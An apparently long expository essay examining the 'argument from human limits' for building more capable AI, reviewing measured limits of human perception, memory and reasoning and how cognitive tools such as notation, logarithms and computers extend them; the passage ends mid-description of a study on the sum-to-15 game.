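# Whether Human Perception and Reasoning Are Too Limited for Some Important Problems Without New Cognitive Tools

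## The argument from human limits

Before the telescope, no astronomer could have measured the distance to any star other than the Sun. The standard method relies on stellar parallax, a small yearly shift in a star's apparent position caused by the Earth's motion around the Sun. The shift is far too small for the naked eye to resolve, so more patience or more observers would hardly have helped without a better instrument.

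Some writers think that humanity faces, or will one day face, important problems that people cannot solve with the senses, reasoning and tools they now have. Several of them conclude that people should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) to solve those problems. This argument has no settled name, so it is called "the argument from human limits" here. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano comes close to stating it outright in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, where he suggests that "AI scientists" might work quite unlike human researchers and so overcome limits that human cognition places on science (Kitano, 2021). Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, gave a much shorter version when he described the company's original mission as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

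Hassabis makes no claim about human limits in that sentence, though. It would make as much sense if people could solve everything without AI, only more slowly. Kitano considers both human limits and speed, and counts faster discovery among the most important things to work on. The argument from speed is separate and probably easier to defend, because it holds even if people could eventually solve every problem on their own.

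The belief that minds need instruments is at least four centuries old. The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon wrote in *Novum Organum* (1620) that neither the bare hand nor the understanding left to itself can achieve much, and that both need "instruments and helps". For the understanding, he proposed a method of climbing from observations to general laws by small steps, skipping none. He likened it to a ruler or compass, which lets an unsteady hand draw as true a line as a steady one. He expected little from devices that sharpen the senses. The English experimenter Robert Hooke expected a great deal from them. In the preface to *Micrographia* (1665), he proposed remedies for the failings of our faculties: telescopes and microscopes as "artificial Organs" for the senses, rules about what to record and how to arrange it for the memory, and a slow, strict comparison of the evidence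 for the reason. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to give every concept a number, so that people could test an argument by arithmetic. In a preface drafted in 1678–79 (translated in *Philosophical Essays*, 1989), he promised "a new kind of tool" that would do far more for the mind than lenses had done for the eye. According to Couturat's reconstruction in *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), he reasoned that a mind can hold only a few ideas at once and loses its way in a long deduction unless written signs guide it. Two people in dispute would then take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" In the twentieth century, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart pursued a similar ambition with computers.

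### Terms

A problem here is a question or practical aim with a standard for success, such as how far away a star is or how doctors can cure a disease. A solution is whatever meets that standard, and a correct answer may be only part of it. For example, a recipe for a vaccine doesn't end an epidemic until somebody makes the doses and gives them to people. We can therefore ask four questions about any problem: whether people can find an answer, whether they can check it, whether they can understand it, and whether having it would be enough. The replies can differ for the same problem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in The Conversation, borrows an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a science-fiction series in which a giant computer announces that the answer to the ultimate question of life is 42. If 42 is correct, the computer has found an answer that nobody understands.

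An unaided mind is one person's senses and brain, with no instruments, writing, notation, computers or collaborators. A cognitive tool is anything outside the brain that lets people detect, remember, represent or work out what they otherwise could not. Microscopes, computers, algebra and written record-keeping all count. People are almost never unaided in this sense. Someone who multiplies two long numbers in her head is using a method that others invented and taught her, so even a test that allows no pen and paper partly measures schooling.

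Colleagues count here as neither part of the unaided mind nor a cognitive tool. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, treat a scientist's colleagues and predecessors as extensions of her mind, perhaps more important ones than any device. That is reasonable, but the argument from human limits depends on a contrast between new tools and extra people. If colleagues counted as tools, a problem that only required hiring more scientists would count as requiring a new tool.

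Lastly, a problem is consequential if solving it would make a large difference to humanity's long-term prospects. Preventing a pandemic that could kill most of the world's population would qualify. Many of the most vivid examples of human limits, such as measuring the distance to a star, probably would not.

### Four senses of "unsolvable"

People call a problem unsolvable in at least four senses, and the claim can be true in one sense but false in another.

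- *By an unaided person.* Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the eyes alone. People with the right detectors pick it up routinely, so, as Boudry and his co-authors remark, whether humans are "closed" to it depends on whether the devices count.
- *By people with today's tools.* For decades biologists had no reliable way to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding one shape by experiment typically took a graduate student an entire PhD, according to an article that Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote for Fortune (2024). "Nobody can predict these shapes with the tools we have" was true for all that time. "No tool could ever do it" was false, as Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold later proved.
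- *By people with any tool.* No gadget would enable a dog to work out whether there is a largest prime number, yet people can settle the question. Some philosophers suspect that human beings are in the dog's position towards certain other questions, a condition they call cognitive closure: a mind of that kind can never form the concepts that the answer requires. If they are right, a different sort of mind might still find the answer.
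- *By any reasoner at all.* The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no step-by-step procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop running. A cleverer machine would fail at that task as surely as a person does.

The argument from human limits works only if the problems it cites can't be solved with today's tools but could be solved with better ones. Facts about the naked eye or mental arithmetic don't establish this, because people stopped relying on those alone long ago. Mysteries permanently closed to human beings don't support the argument either, at least if AI is to be a tool in human hands, because a better tool wouldn't help people solve them. If AI is instead to be a different sort of mind that finds the answers itself, people may be unable to understand them.

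Bacon made almost the same distinction in 1620. He wrote that the ancient sceptics held simply that nothing can be known. He agreed with them that people could not learn much about nature by the methods then in use, but he concluded that they should devise better ones.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human perception and reasoning have limits.
2. Some consequential problems demand more than people can do with the tools they have.
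3. Such problems yield only to new cognitive tools, and not to more effort, more people or better institutions.
4. More capable AI is the tool they need.
5. The benefits of building it outweigh the risks, and it beats the alternatives.

The argument's conclusion is that people should build more capable AI. Few of its supporters write down all five steps, and much of the disagreement arises because people attack or defend different steps.

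Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Even Boudry and colleagues, who wrote against pessimists about human knowledge, accept that unaided brains have limits. The board game Go provides an example. In 2017 the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a program called AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that after thousands of years of human study, not a single person had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules and learnt by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Strong players had not known how far they were from the best play, which suggests that people can be unaware of a limit until something passes it. But Go is not a consequential problem, so the case supports premise 1 without settling premise 2. Establishing premise 2 requires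 naming a consequential problem and showing where present tools fall short of it.

Bacon argues for premise 3 by analogy in his preface. Suppose that workers try to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more workers, then keep only the strong ones, and finally train those like athletes. A sober onlooker would think them madder at every step, because they need machinery and none of these measures supplies it. Bacon thought that scholars made the same mistake when they put their hopes in greater numbers, sharper individual wits or drilling everyone in logic. Hassabis gives a modern counterpart in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, where he points out that searching through every possible shape of a protein, or every line of play in Go, would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. More searching of the same kind would not have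 been enough, so his teams had to build programs that learn where to look.

These examples make it plausible that some problems are like the obelisk, but they do not show that any particular consequential problem is. The protein case also provides evidence against the comparison. AlphaFold learnt from about 170,000 structures, by Fortune's count, that biologists had determined in the laboratory over several decades. That work did not solve the problem on its own, but without it AlphaFold would have had nothing to learn from. The word "only" is therefore the weakest part of premise 3. Without it the premise is easy to believe, but extra researchers and better institutions then become alternatives to AI, and premise 5 requires a comparison between them and AI.

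The example of the star counts against premise 4. The tool astronomers lacked was an optical instrument for measuring tiny angles, and a more powerful reasoner with the same eyes would have got no further until it had built one. A supporter of AI can answer that such a reasoner would have invented the telescope sooner. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from speed. Boudry and colleagues also argue at length for cognitive tools without singling out AI. They expect instruments, mathematics, metaphors and collaboration to keep combining in ways nobody can foresee, and their case alone gives no reason to think that one particular tool is required.

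Leibniz's record should also make us less confident that we can name the right tool in advance. He estimated that a few well-chosen people could finish his numerical language in five years and have the parts on morals and metaphysics ready in two. The editors of his essays note that he never completed it to his satisfaction. Still, Couturat regards the infinitesimal calculus as the project's most successful sample and traces it to the same search for better signs. Better notation helped in mathematics but not in ethics, where Leibniz had expected some of the earliest results.

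One could also reject premise 4 by arguing that nobody could build the necessary kind of AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* presents what it calls a formal proof that creating human-level general AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning possible in principle but infeasible in practice, even for an engineer with perfect data and any learning method anyone might invent. The proof applies to one formal model of that task. It matters for premise 4 only if the problems in question require general, human-like intelligence, and AlphaFold, which does one narrow job, shows that at least some problems do not.

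Leibniz also anticipated premise 5 when he wrote that other gifts can leave people worse off, but "correct reasoning alone can only be for the good". Anyone who accepted both that claim and premise 4 would already have most of premise 5. But the claim is hard to believe as it stands, because a person can reason correctly towards a cruel end. Hooke was more cautious, and called the repair of human reason the most hazardous part of his programme, since in trying to enlarge our knowledge we might make it weak and uncertain. Even if AI would do more good than harm, premise 5 also requires it to do better than the other things people could try, including narrower programs, slower development and other kinds of tools.

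A person can consistently accept the first three premises and reject the last two. For example, an epidemiologist might believe that people cannot detect a new pandemic early enough with present tools, that more doctors and better-run health agencies would not close the gap, and that the missing tool is a cheap sensor that picks up unknown pathogens in sewage. She accepts premises 1 to 3 for this problem but rejects premise 4, because she thinks the difficulty is detection and she already knows what she would do with the data. She may also reject premise 5 because very capable AI could help someone design a pathogen. If a colleague persuaded her that only AI could make sense of the sensor's readings, she would have to give up her objection to premise 4 but could keep her objection to premise 5.

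## Measured limits of the senses and of reasoning

Premise 1, that human perception and reasoning have limits, supports very little until someone measures those limits. Practice might close a twofold gap, but closing a millionfold one probably requires a machine. Physiologists and psychologists have measured many of them, and some limits are much firmer than others.

### The senses

The eye responds to light with wavelengths between roughly 380 and 750 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a range of just under one doubling. Astronomers and physicists work with the same kind of radiation at wavelengths from a hundredth of a nanometre (gamma rays) to ten kilometres (radio waves), a range of about fifty doublings. Hearing covers a larger share of the range of sound, about ten doublings of frequency in a healthy young person.

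| What a person detects | Unaided limit | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength of light | about 380 to 750 nanometres | X-rays and gamma rays below; infrared, microwaves and radio waves above |
| Angle between two points | about 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) | linked radio telescopes separate points more than two million times closer together |
| Size of an object at reading distance | about 0.1 millimetres | a typical bacterium is about 100 times smaller, and many viruses are about 1,000 times smaller |
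| Pitch of a sound | about 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second | elephants rumble below this range, some bats call at over 100,000, and medical ultrasound runs to millions |

The second row shows that stellar parallax is far too small to see with the naked eye. Even the nearest star after the Sun shifts by only about one and a half arcseconds, roughly one-fortieth of the smallest angle the eye can resolve. People can still see thousands of stars, because a bright enough point is visible however small it looks. The figure of 0.1 millimetres is therefore only a rough guide, since people can see smaller specks if they shine or contrast strongly with their background.

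The tiny percentages that popular accounts often give for the visible share of the spectrum mean little, because they depend on where one stops counting radio waves and on whether one counts wavelengths, frequencies or doublings. The eye's sensitivity to dim light already leaves little room for improvement. After half an hour in the dark, a person can detect a flash from which the eye's receptors absorb only about ten photons, the smallest units of light. A more serious gap is that people cannot sense some things that can kill them, such as carbon monoxide or radioactivity.

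Instruments have exceeded every limit in the table. But a person still has to judge, remember and combine their data, and the measured limits on these abilities are much lower.

### Judging and remembering

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collects experiments in which people identified stimuli that varied in only one respect. In one of them, the psychologist Irwin Pollack assigned a number to each of several tones, played them one at a time and asked listeners for the number. He told them the correct number after each answer. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

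Miller expressed the results in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. As Pollack added tones, the information his listeners conveyed levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. Spreading the tones over a wider range hardly changed this limit. Listeners who could distinguish five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not distinguish all ten when they were mixed. Other experimenters found that people could identify about five levels of loudness, four strengths of salt water, and ten to fifteen positions of a pointer along a line.

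Yet people recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Miller's explanation was that faces differ in many respects at once, and that each extra respect adds information, though less than it would on its own. People could place a dot in a square with 4.6 bits of accuracy, or about 24 positions, whereas two independent judgements along a line should have given 6.5 bits. The limit of about six tones holds for most listeners, but people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes, which Miller said he could not explain.

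Miller's "seven" is better known as a claim about memory, since most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. He found the number in experiments on both judgement and memory, and suspected that this was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide variety of later data and argued that the true limit is three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person has learnt to treat as one. People manage seven digits partly by rehearsing them silently and grouping them, and when experimenters prevent both, the number drops to around four.

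Psychologists still disagree about what this number measures. Cowan suggested that attention holds only a few items, while other kinds of short-term storage are limited by how quickly their contents fade. Taatgen, in *Dispelling the magic*, replied that a theory of memory should explain a capacity limit, and that assuming a fixed store explains nothing. Rensink, in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, pointed out that the estimate for vision depends on the task. Experiments give about four items when people look for a change in a scene, but only one when they have to establish that nothing has changed. Premise 1 can still hold despite this disagreement, because all the estimates are small.

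Experts can hold far more than four items in mind by grouping them into familiar units. The letters BBCUSANHS are nine items to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations, but three to a reader who knows the BBC, the USA and the NHS. Miller thought that such regrouping lets people stretch the limit, and he wanted psychologists to study it much more. It can greatly increase how much people remember. In 2019 the Mongolian memory champion Munkhshur Narmandakh looked at pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and later recited 1,467 of them, according to The New York Times (2024).

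Such feats require long preparation. Memory champions typically imagine a walk through a familiar place and set the items down along the route. Other experts depend on patterns in the material. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that skilled typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters instead of English. This matters for research because the useful groups in a new problem may not be known yet, and researchers then have to find them.

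### How many variables at once

Reasoning requires people to relate items to one another as well as remember them. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) measured how many variables a person can relate at once. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data used, so that inexperience could not easily explain a failure. Participants saw bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics, each with an incomplete written description, and had to choose the wording that matched the graph.

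Each description concerned an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another. The following example builds up an interaction step by step, using an imaginary trial of fertiliser on tomato plants.

- *Two-way:* Fertiliser raises the yield more with daily watering than with weekly watering.
- *Three-way:* That difference is bigger in sun than in shade.
- *Four-way:* The growth in that difference, from shade to sun, is bigger in clay soil than in sandy soil.

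Most people can picture the first statement and, with some effort, the second. A reader can reach the limit by trying to decide, without writing anything down, whether the bars below agree with the last statement.

```
Yield per plant, in kilograms

CLAY SOIL
  Sun,   daily water    no fertiliser  █████ 5
                        fertiliser     ████████████ 12
  Sun,   weekly water   no fertiliser  ████ 4
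                        fertiliser     ██████ 6
  Shade, daily water    no fertiliser  ███ 3
                        fertiliser     ███████ 7
  Shade, weekly water   no fertiliser  ██ 2
                        fertiliser     █████ 5

SANDY SOIL
  Sun,   daily water    no fertiliser  ███ 3
                        fertiliser     ███████████ 11
  Sun,   weekly water   no fertiliser  ██ 2
                        fertiliser     █████ 5
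  Shade, daily water    no fertiliser  ██ 2
                        fertiliser     ██████ 6
  Shade, weekly water   no fertiliser  █ 1
                        fertiliser     ██ 2
```

The bars match it. In clay soil, watering daily instead of weekly raises the effect of fertiliser by 5 kilograms in sun (from 2 to 7) and by 1 in shade (from 3 to 4), so the increase is 4 kilograms larger in sun. In sandy soil, it raises the effect by 5 kilograms in sun (from 3 to 8) and by 3 in shade (from 1 to 4), so the increase is only 2 kilograms larger in sun. Readers can easily be misled because the largest single effect of fertiliser, 8 kilograms, occurs in sandy soil.

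Halford's participants became slower and less accurate between three-way and four-way problems, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland (2005), their comments on four-way problems included "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Larger problems also contain more to read, which could have caused the same decline. To rule this out, the researchers compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about the same number of bars and amount of text. They concluded that people can process at most four variables.

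Thirty people is a small sample, and laboratory tasks differ from research problems. The researchers deliberately made this task unusual. They chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, which makes the problem hard to split into smaller ones, and much of a scientist's skill is in finding such splits. Even the tomato example, which is very hard to take in at a glance, can be solved on paper with fourteen subtractions and one comparison.

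The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people can understand than about what answers they can find. A statistician can calculate a five-way interaction correctly, and a colleague can check the calculation, even if neither can picture what the interaction means.

### Errors that people do not notice

Halford's participants at least knew when they were lost. People who misjudge growth and accumulation often feel sure of a wrong answer.

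Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to extend rapidly growing series by intuition. One series was an imaginary pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants had to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Adding the latest yearly increase five more times gives only 613. Participants' predictions were far too low, and they did no better with graphs than with numbers. The same mistake early in an epidemic would leave a health minister badly unprepared.

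Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested an even simpler kind of reasoning. They showed people, including graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Almost all the students could read off when the most customers were entering, but fewer than half could tell when the shop was fullest. It is fullest when the lines for entering and leaving cross, because until then more people come in than go out. The error persisted when the researchers changed the display, the setting and the incentives.

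They traced it to a rule of thumb: people assume that a stock, a quantity that builds up, rises and falls with the flow into it. If ten customers enter a shop and six leave in one minute, and eight enter and seven leave in the next, the inflow has dropped but the shop is fuller. The same rule would lead people to expect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to fall as soon as emissions fall, but it keeps rising as long as more enters the atmosphere than leaves it.

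These errors differ from the capacity limits that Miller and Halford measured. The shop problem involves only two flows and requires little memory, and every student could add and subtract. They got it wrong because they did not see that there was anything to work out. This supports premise 1 but slightly weakens the case for premise 3, because compound growth and accumulation need no new tool. Better teaching or a habit of doing the sum might be enough.

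### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to put a single speed on human behaviour. They estimated how many different things a person could do in the next second that would matter to the task in hand, and expressed the result in bits. A very good typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

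2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister explained the same result in an interview with The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is close to the 1,024 possibilities that ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish.

The figure is also low when finger speed plays no part. The two researchers looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they study the cube first and move it afterwards. In one record attempt, the solver inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at just under 12 bits per second. The memory champion with her 1,467 digits took in only about 5 bits per second. The highest estimates in their survey, for reading, speech and recognising objects, are 28 to 50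 bits per second. They calculate that the light receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The senses as a whole therefore gather about 100 million times as much information as people act on.

Part of the explanation is that people seem to follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and nobody knows why they cannot.

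The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person standing or help them recover from a stumble, and that counting these would make the rate vastly higher. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The result also depends on which units researchers count. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second when they count sounds and about 13 when they count words.

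There is also some evidence that the rate is not constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier support for a constant rate came from simple choices, such as pressing the right button. They had people follow a moving target instead, and separated what could have been planned in each movement from what corrected errors. The information in the corrections rose as the task became harder. If this holds more widely, the figure of 10 bits per second partly reflects how much effort a task demands, and people may be able to process information faster.

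Researchers also dispute whether the limit lies inside the brain. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to remove a "bandwidth problem" that arises because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, shares much of this scepticism but cautions that all existing measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, though nobody has yet measured one.

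None of this brings deliberate choice close to the speed of the senses. But bits per second are a poor measure of insight. A typist copying nonsense may produce more bits in a minute than a mathematician who thinks for a year and then writes a one-line proof. The estimate is more useful for judging how much one person can take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that somebody who absorbed information at this rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Even a person with excellent judgement cannot read everything relevant to a large problem.

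### Limits as a cause of human intelligence

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human limits are more than defects, because they explain why human intelligence has the form it does. He starts from limits on time, computation and communication. Even a long life provides well under a million hours of experience, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

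Griffiths then derives familiar abilities from these limits. Short lives favour people who learn from a few examples, because somebody who needed thousands of encounters with tigers to recognise one would die before learning to do so. Limited brain capacity favours people who break a task into parts. Computer scientists have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions come from a table too large for anyone to memorise. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Their methods fit in a short booklet, so they are far easier to learn and pass on.

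*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) extends the idea to mathematics, arguing that mathematicians invent new concepts because they cannot cope with many old ones at once. Suppose a person can compare only ten ideas at a time and needs to find the right one among 10,000. Sorting them into ten groups, each with ten subgroups, and so on, makes it possible to find the idea in four rounds of ten comparisons, whereas going through the whole list could take up to 10,000. On this view, a mind with an enormous memory might never bother to sort the ideas, and so might miss a concept that turns out to be useful elsewhere.

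That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Aenugu draws on episodes from the history of mathematics in which frustration came before invention, and cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak support for it. The saving also comes from the sorting, which a mind with a larger memory could do as well. Griffiths and Aenugu both assume that the limits exist. They give a reason to doubt that removing a limit would always help, so their argument bears more on premise 4, that AI is the tool people need, than on premise 1.

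Griffiths argues that because people cannot merge their brains, they developed language, teaching and writing, and institutions that let some of them specialise. Almost every experiment above tested one person working alone on a task that lasted between half a second and a few minutes. The results are strong evidence about what one person can do in that time. They do not establish a limit on what thousands of people can work out over decades, when each understands a different part of the problem and later researchers build on what earlier ones wrote down, even if each generation then has more to learn.

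Communities do inherit one of the limits. Their members can exchange results only at the speed of speaking and reading, and somebody eventually has to fit the parts together. A community could not solve a problem if, like Halford's five-way interactions, it had too many parts that make sense only when one person considers them together, and nobody could find a way to split it. Halford and his colleagues had to construct problems of that kind deliberately. Measurements of people cannot establish whether any important problem is like that, because the answer depends on the problem itself.

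## How cognitive tools extend what people can do

The limits that psychologists measure in unaided individuals matter less if a tool can take over the step where a person fails. Cognitive tools do this in four main ways. They turn signals people cannot sense into ones they can, store information outside the head, represent a problem differently so that a hard step becomes easy, or do some of the computation. Many tools do more than one of these.

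### Detecting and storing

A Geiger counter makes radioactivity audible. A particle of radiation enters a tube of gas and knocks electrons off some of the atoms. A high voltage speeds up these electrons until they knock many more loose, and the resulting pulse of current makes a loudspeaker click. Boudry and colleagues describe X-ray film and gravitational-wave detectors similarly, as equipment that translates physical phenomena into a form the senses can take in. These instruments don't help with the reasoning that follows. Someone who hears the clicks still has to work out whether they come from a leaking container or from the granite under the floor.

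Writing reduces how much people have to remember at once. Most people cannot multiply 4,583 by 7,219 in their heads, because they have to remember the earlier results while they work out the later ones, and short-term memory holds only a few items. The calculation is routine on paper because the earlier results are written down.

```
        4,583
      × 7,219
   ----------
       41,247     4,583 × 9
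       45,830     4,583 × 10
      916,600     4,583 × 200
   32,081,000     4,583 × 7,000
   ----------
   33,084,677
```

To multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, a person only has to multiply one digit by another and add any carried digit, sixteen times, and then add up the columns. She writes down the intermediate results, so she doesn't have to keep them all in her head.

An external store of information is useful only if people can write to it and read from it easily. Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), demonstrated this by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, the letters got bigger when the writer hurried, and the arm soon tired. He thought that people who had only ever had pencils this heavy would have kept different records and been less inclined toward long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments.

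### Changing the representation

Engelbart also imagined somebody herding 27 sheep without numbers. She would have to remember what each sheep looked like and check for every one. If she can count, she only needs to remember the number 27, which replaces a task that people do badly with one they do well.

Logarithms do the same for multiplication. The Scottish mathematician John Napier published them in 1614, and in a passage that Aenugu quotes he complained that nothing in mathematics was more tedious than long multiplications and divisions, which also invited "many slippery errors". In the version that became standard soon afterwards, the logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 100 is 10², and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, whose logarithm is 5, or 2 + 3. The same holds for any two positive numbers,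 because:

10ᵃ × 10ᵇ = 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ

Most logarithms are not whole numbers, so people looked them up in printed tables. With a table that gives five decimal places, the earlier multiplication goes like this:

```
logarithm of 4,583                  3.66115    (look up)
logarithm of 7,219                  3.85848    (look up)
                                    -------
sum                                 7.51963    (add)

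number whose logarithm is 7.51963   33,085,000 (look up in reverse)
```

The exact answer is 33,084,677, so rounding has made the result wrong by about one part in 100,000. But three look-ups and one addition have replaced sixteen small multiplications and a long addition. Logarithms save even more work with roots. To find a cube root, a person divides the number's logarithm by three and looks up the result.

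Replacing multiplication with addition would have been little use without tables of logarithms. Somebody had to work out thousands of logarithms by hand before anyone else could save time with them, so anyone who used a table also relied on stored information and other people's earlier computation.

In one game, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9 that neither has already picked. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Ann has picked 2 and 5, Ben has picked 7 and 8, and it is Ann's turn. Most people need a while to see what she should do.

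Now arrange the numbers in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15.

```
  The square         The game so far

  2   7   6          Ann  Ben   .
  9   5   1           .   Ann   .
  4   3   8           .    .   Ben
```

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and each set is one of the square's eight lines. Three numbers therefore win if and only if they lie in a line, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Ann can take 4, in the bottom left corner. She can then complete the left-hand column with 9 or a diagonal with 6, and Ben can block only one of them. Taking 9 would also give her two threats.

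The two versions contain the same information but call for different operations. In the number version the player adds numbers and remembers the totals, while in the line version she looks for a line. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998), 90 undergraduates played against a computer until they had drawn ten games in a row, using the number version, the line version or a third version with coloured circles. They took longest to master the number version. They also learnt less from it. The computer always moved first, and a player could secure a draw by choosing any even number (a corner of the square) on each of her first two turns. Students who played with lines usually discovered a flexible form of this rule. Those who played with numbers were more likely to find one sequence of moves that worked and repeat it, without noticing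 that other even numbers would have worked equally well.

*Transparent representation* uses this game to introduce a remark by the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon: "Solving a problem simply means representing it so as to make the solution transparent." That is too strong as a general rule, because a new representation can help only with information that people already have or can get. A naked-eye astronomer could not have worked out how far away a star is by drawing the night sky differently, because she lacked the measurements.

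### Handing over the computation

A person using a table of logarithms still has to do the addition herself, but a computer can do the whole calculation for her. Climate scientists, for example, divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells, write rules for how heat, air and moisture pass between neighbouring cells, and have a computer apply those rules repeatedly. As Boudry and colleagues point out, no scientist could model the climate with her brain alone, but with such tools she doesn't have to.

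People also hand much smaller computations over to tools. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it fits before they decide where to put it.

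People traditionally had to state every step of a computation before a machine could do it. Programs that learn from examples have loosened this requirement. Nobody wrote down the rules that AlphaFold uses to predict a protein's shape, although people still had to supply the examples and define what counted as a good prediction.

### When a new representation is worth seeking

Looking for a better representation takes time that people could spend on the problem itself, and the search may come to nothing. Aenugu proposes a rule for when it is worth the trouble. Let X be the problem, R the stock of concepts and methods that somebody already has, and r a possible new one. She should look for r when:

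```
E[ C_discover(r) + C*(X; R ∪ {r}) ]  <  E[ C_solve | X, R ]
```

- `C_discover(r)` is the cost of discovering the new abstraction, whether in time, effort or computing.
- `C*(X; R ∪ {r})` is the lowest cost of solving the problem once r has joined the stock.
- `C_solve | X, R` is the cost of solving the problem with the old stock alone. It includes only the work that remains, so effort already spent is no reason to carry on.
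- `E` stands for the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, because nobody knows these costs in advance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an astronomer has 5,000 long multiplications to do. Each takes five minutes by hand or one minute with a table of logarithms, but inventing logarithms and compiling the table would take 10,000 hours. Working by hand would take her about 417 hours, while making and using the table would take about 10,083, so she should work by hand. But if a hundred astronomers each have 5,000 multiplications, they would need about 41,700 hours in total by hand and about 18,300 with the table, including the time to make it, so the table is well worth making. Aenugu likewise argues that an abstraction can be worth the effort of developing because it reduces the work on later problems as well as on the one that prompted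 it.

People can't see these totals while they work, so she suggests judging by their progress per unit of effort. When that rate stays low, they get bored by repetitive work, get frustrated by failed attempts, or can't plan far enough ahead to reach a solution. These are signs that a new representation might be worth seeking, but they aren't very reliable, since a good approach can also produce nothing visible for years.

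The effort required for discovery is even harder to judge, as Leibniz's unfinished numerical language shows. Aenugu deliberately leaves open how people find new abstractions, so they can use her inequality to see what to compare, but not to estimate its most uncertain part.

She argues more broadly that human limits, including a low tolerance for tedium as well as small memories, help to produce good abstractions. People who tire of long calculations have a reason to look for a shorter method, whereas a machine with plenty of computing power might just do all the multiplications and never invent logarithms.

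Her inequality supports part of this. Limits make it harder to carry on in the old way, which raises the right-hand side, so searching for something new becomes worthwhile sooner. But limits can also raise the left-hand side, because a person who tires easily and remembers little will have more trouble discovering the new abstraction. Whether limits help overall depends on which side they raise more, and the inequality does not show that.

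*Comparing different levels of interaction constraints for deriving visual problem isomorphs* (Dou, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues, 2010) provides some indirect evidence from the sum-to-15 game. The study analysed results from 100 people, mostly computing students, who had 20 minutes to look for a strategy. One group of 20 worked in their heads, and another used pen and paper. A third had several sets of cards numbered 1 to 9, and a fourth had a single set. The last group also had a single set, but had to keep the cards inside a square frame just large enough for three rows of three.

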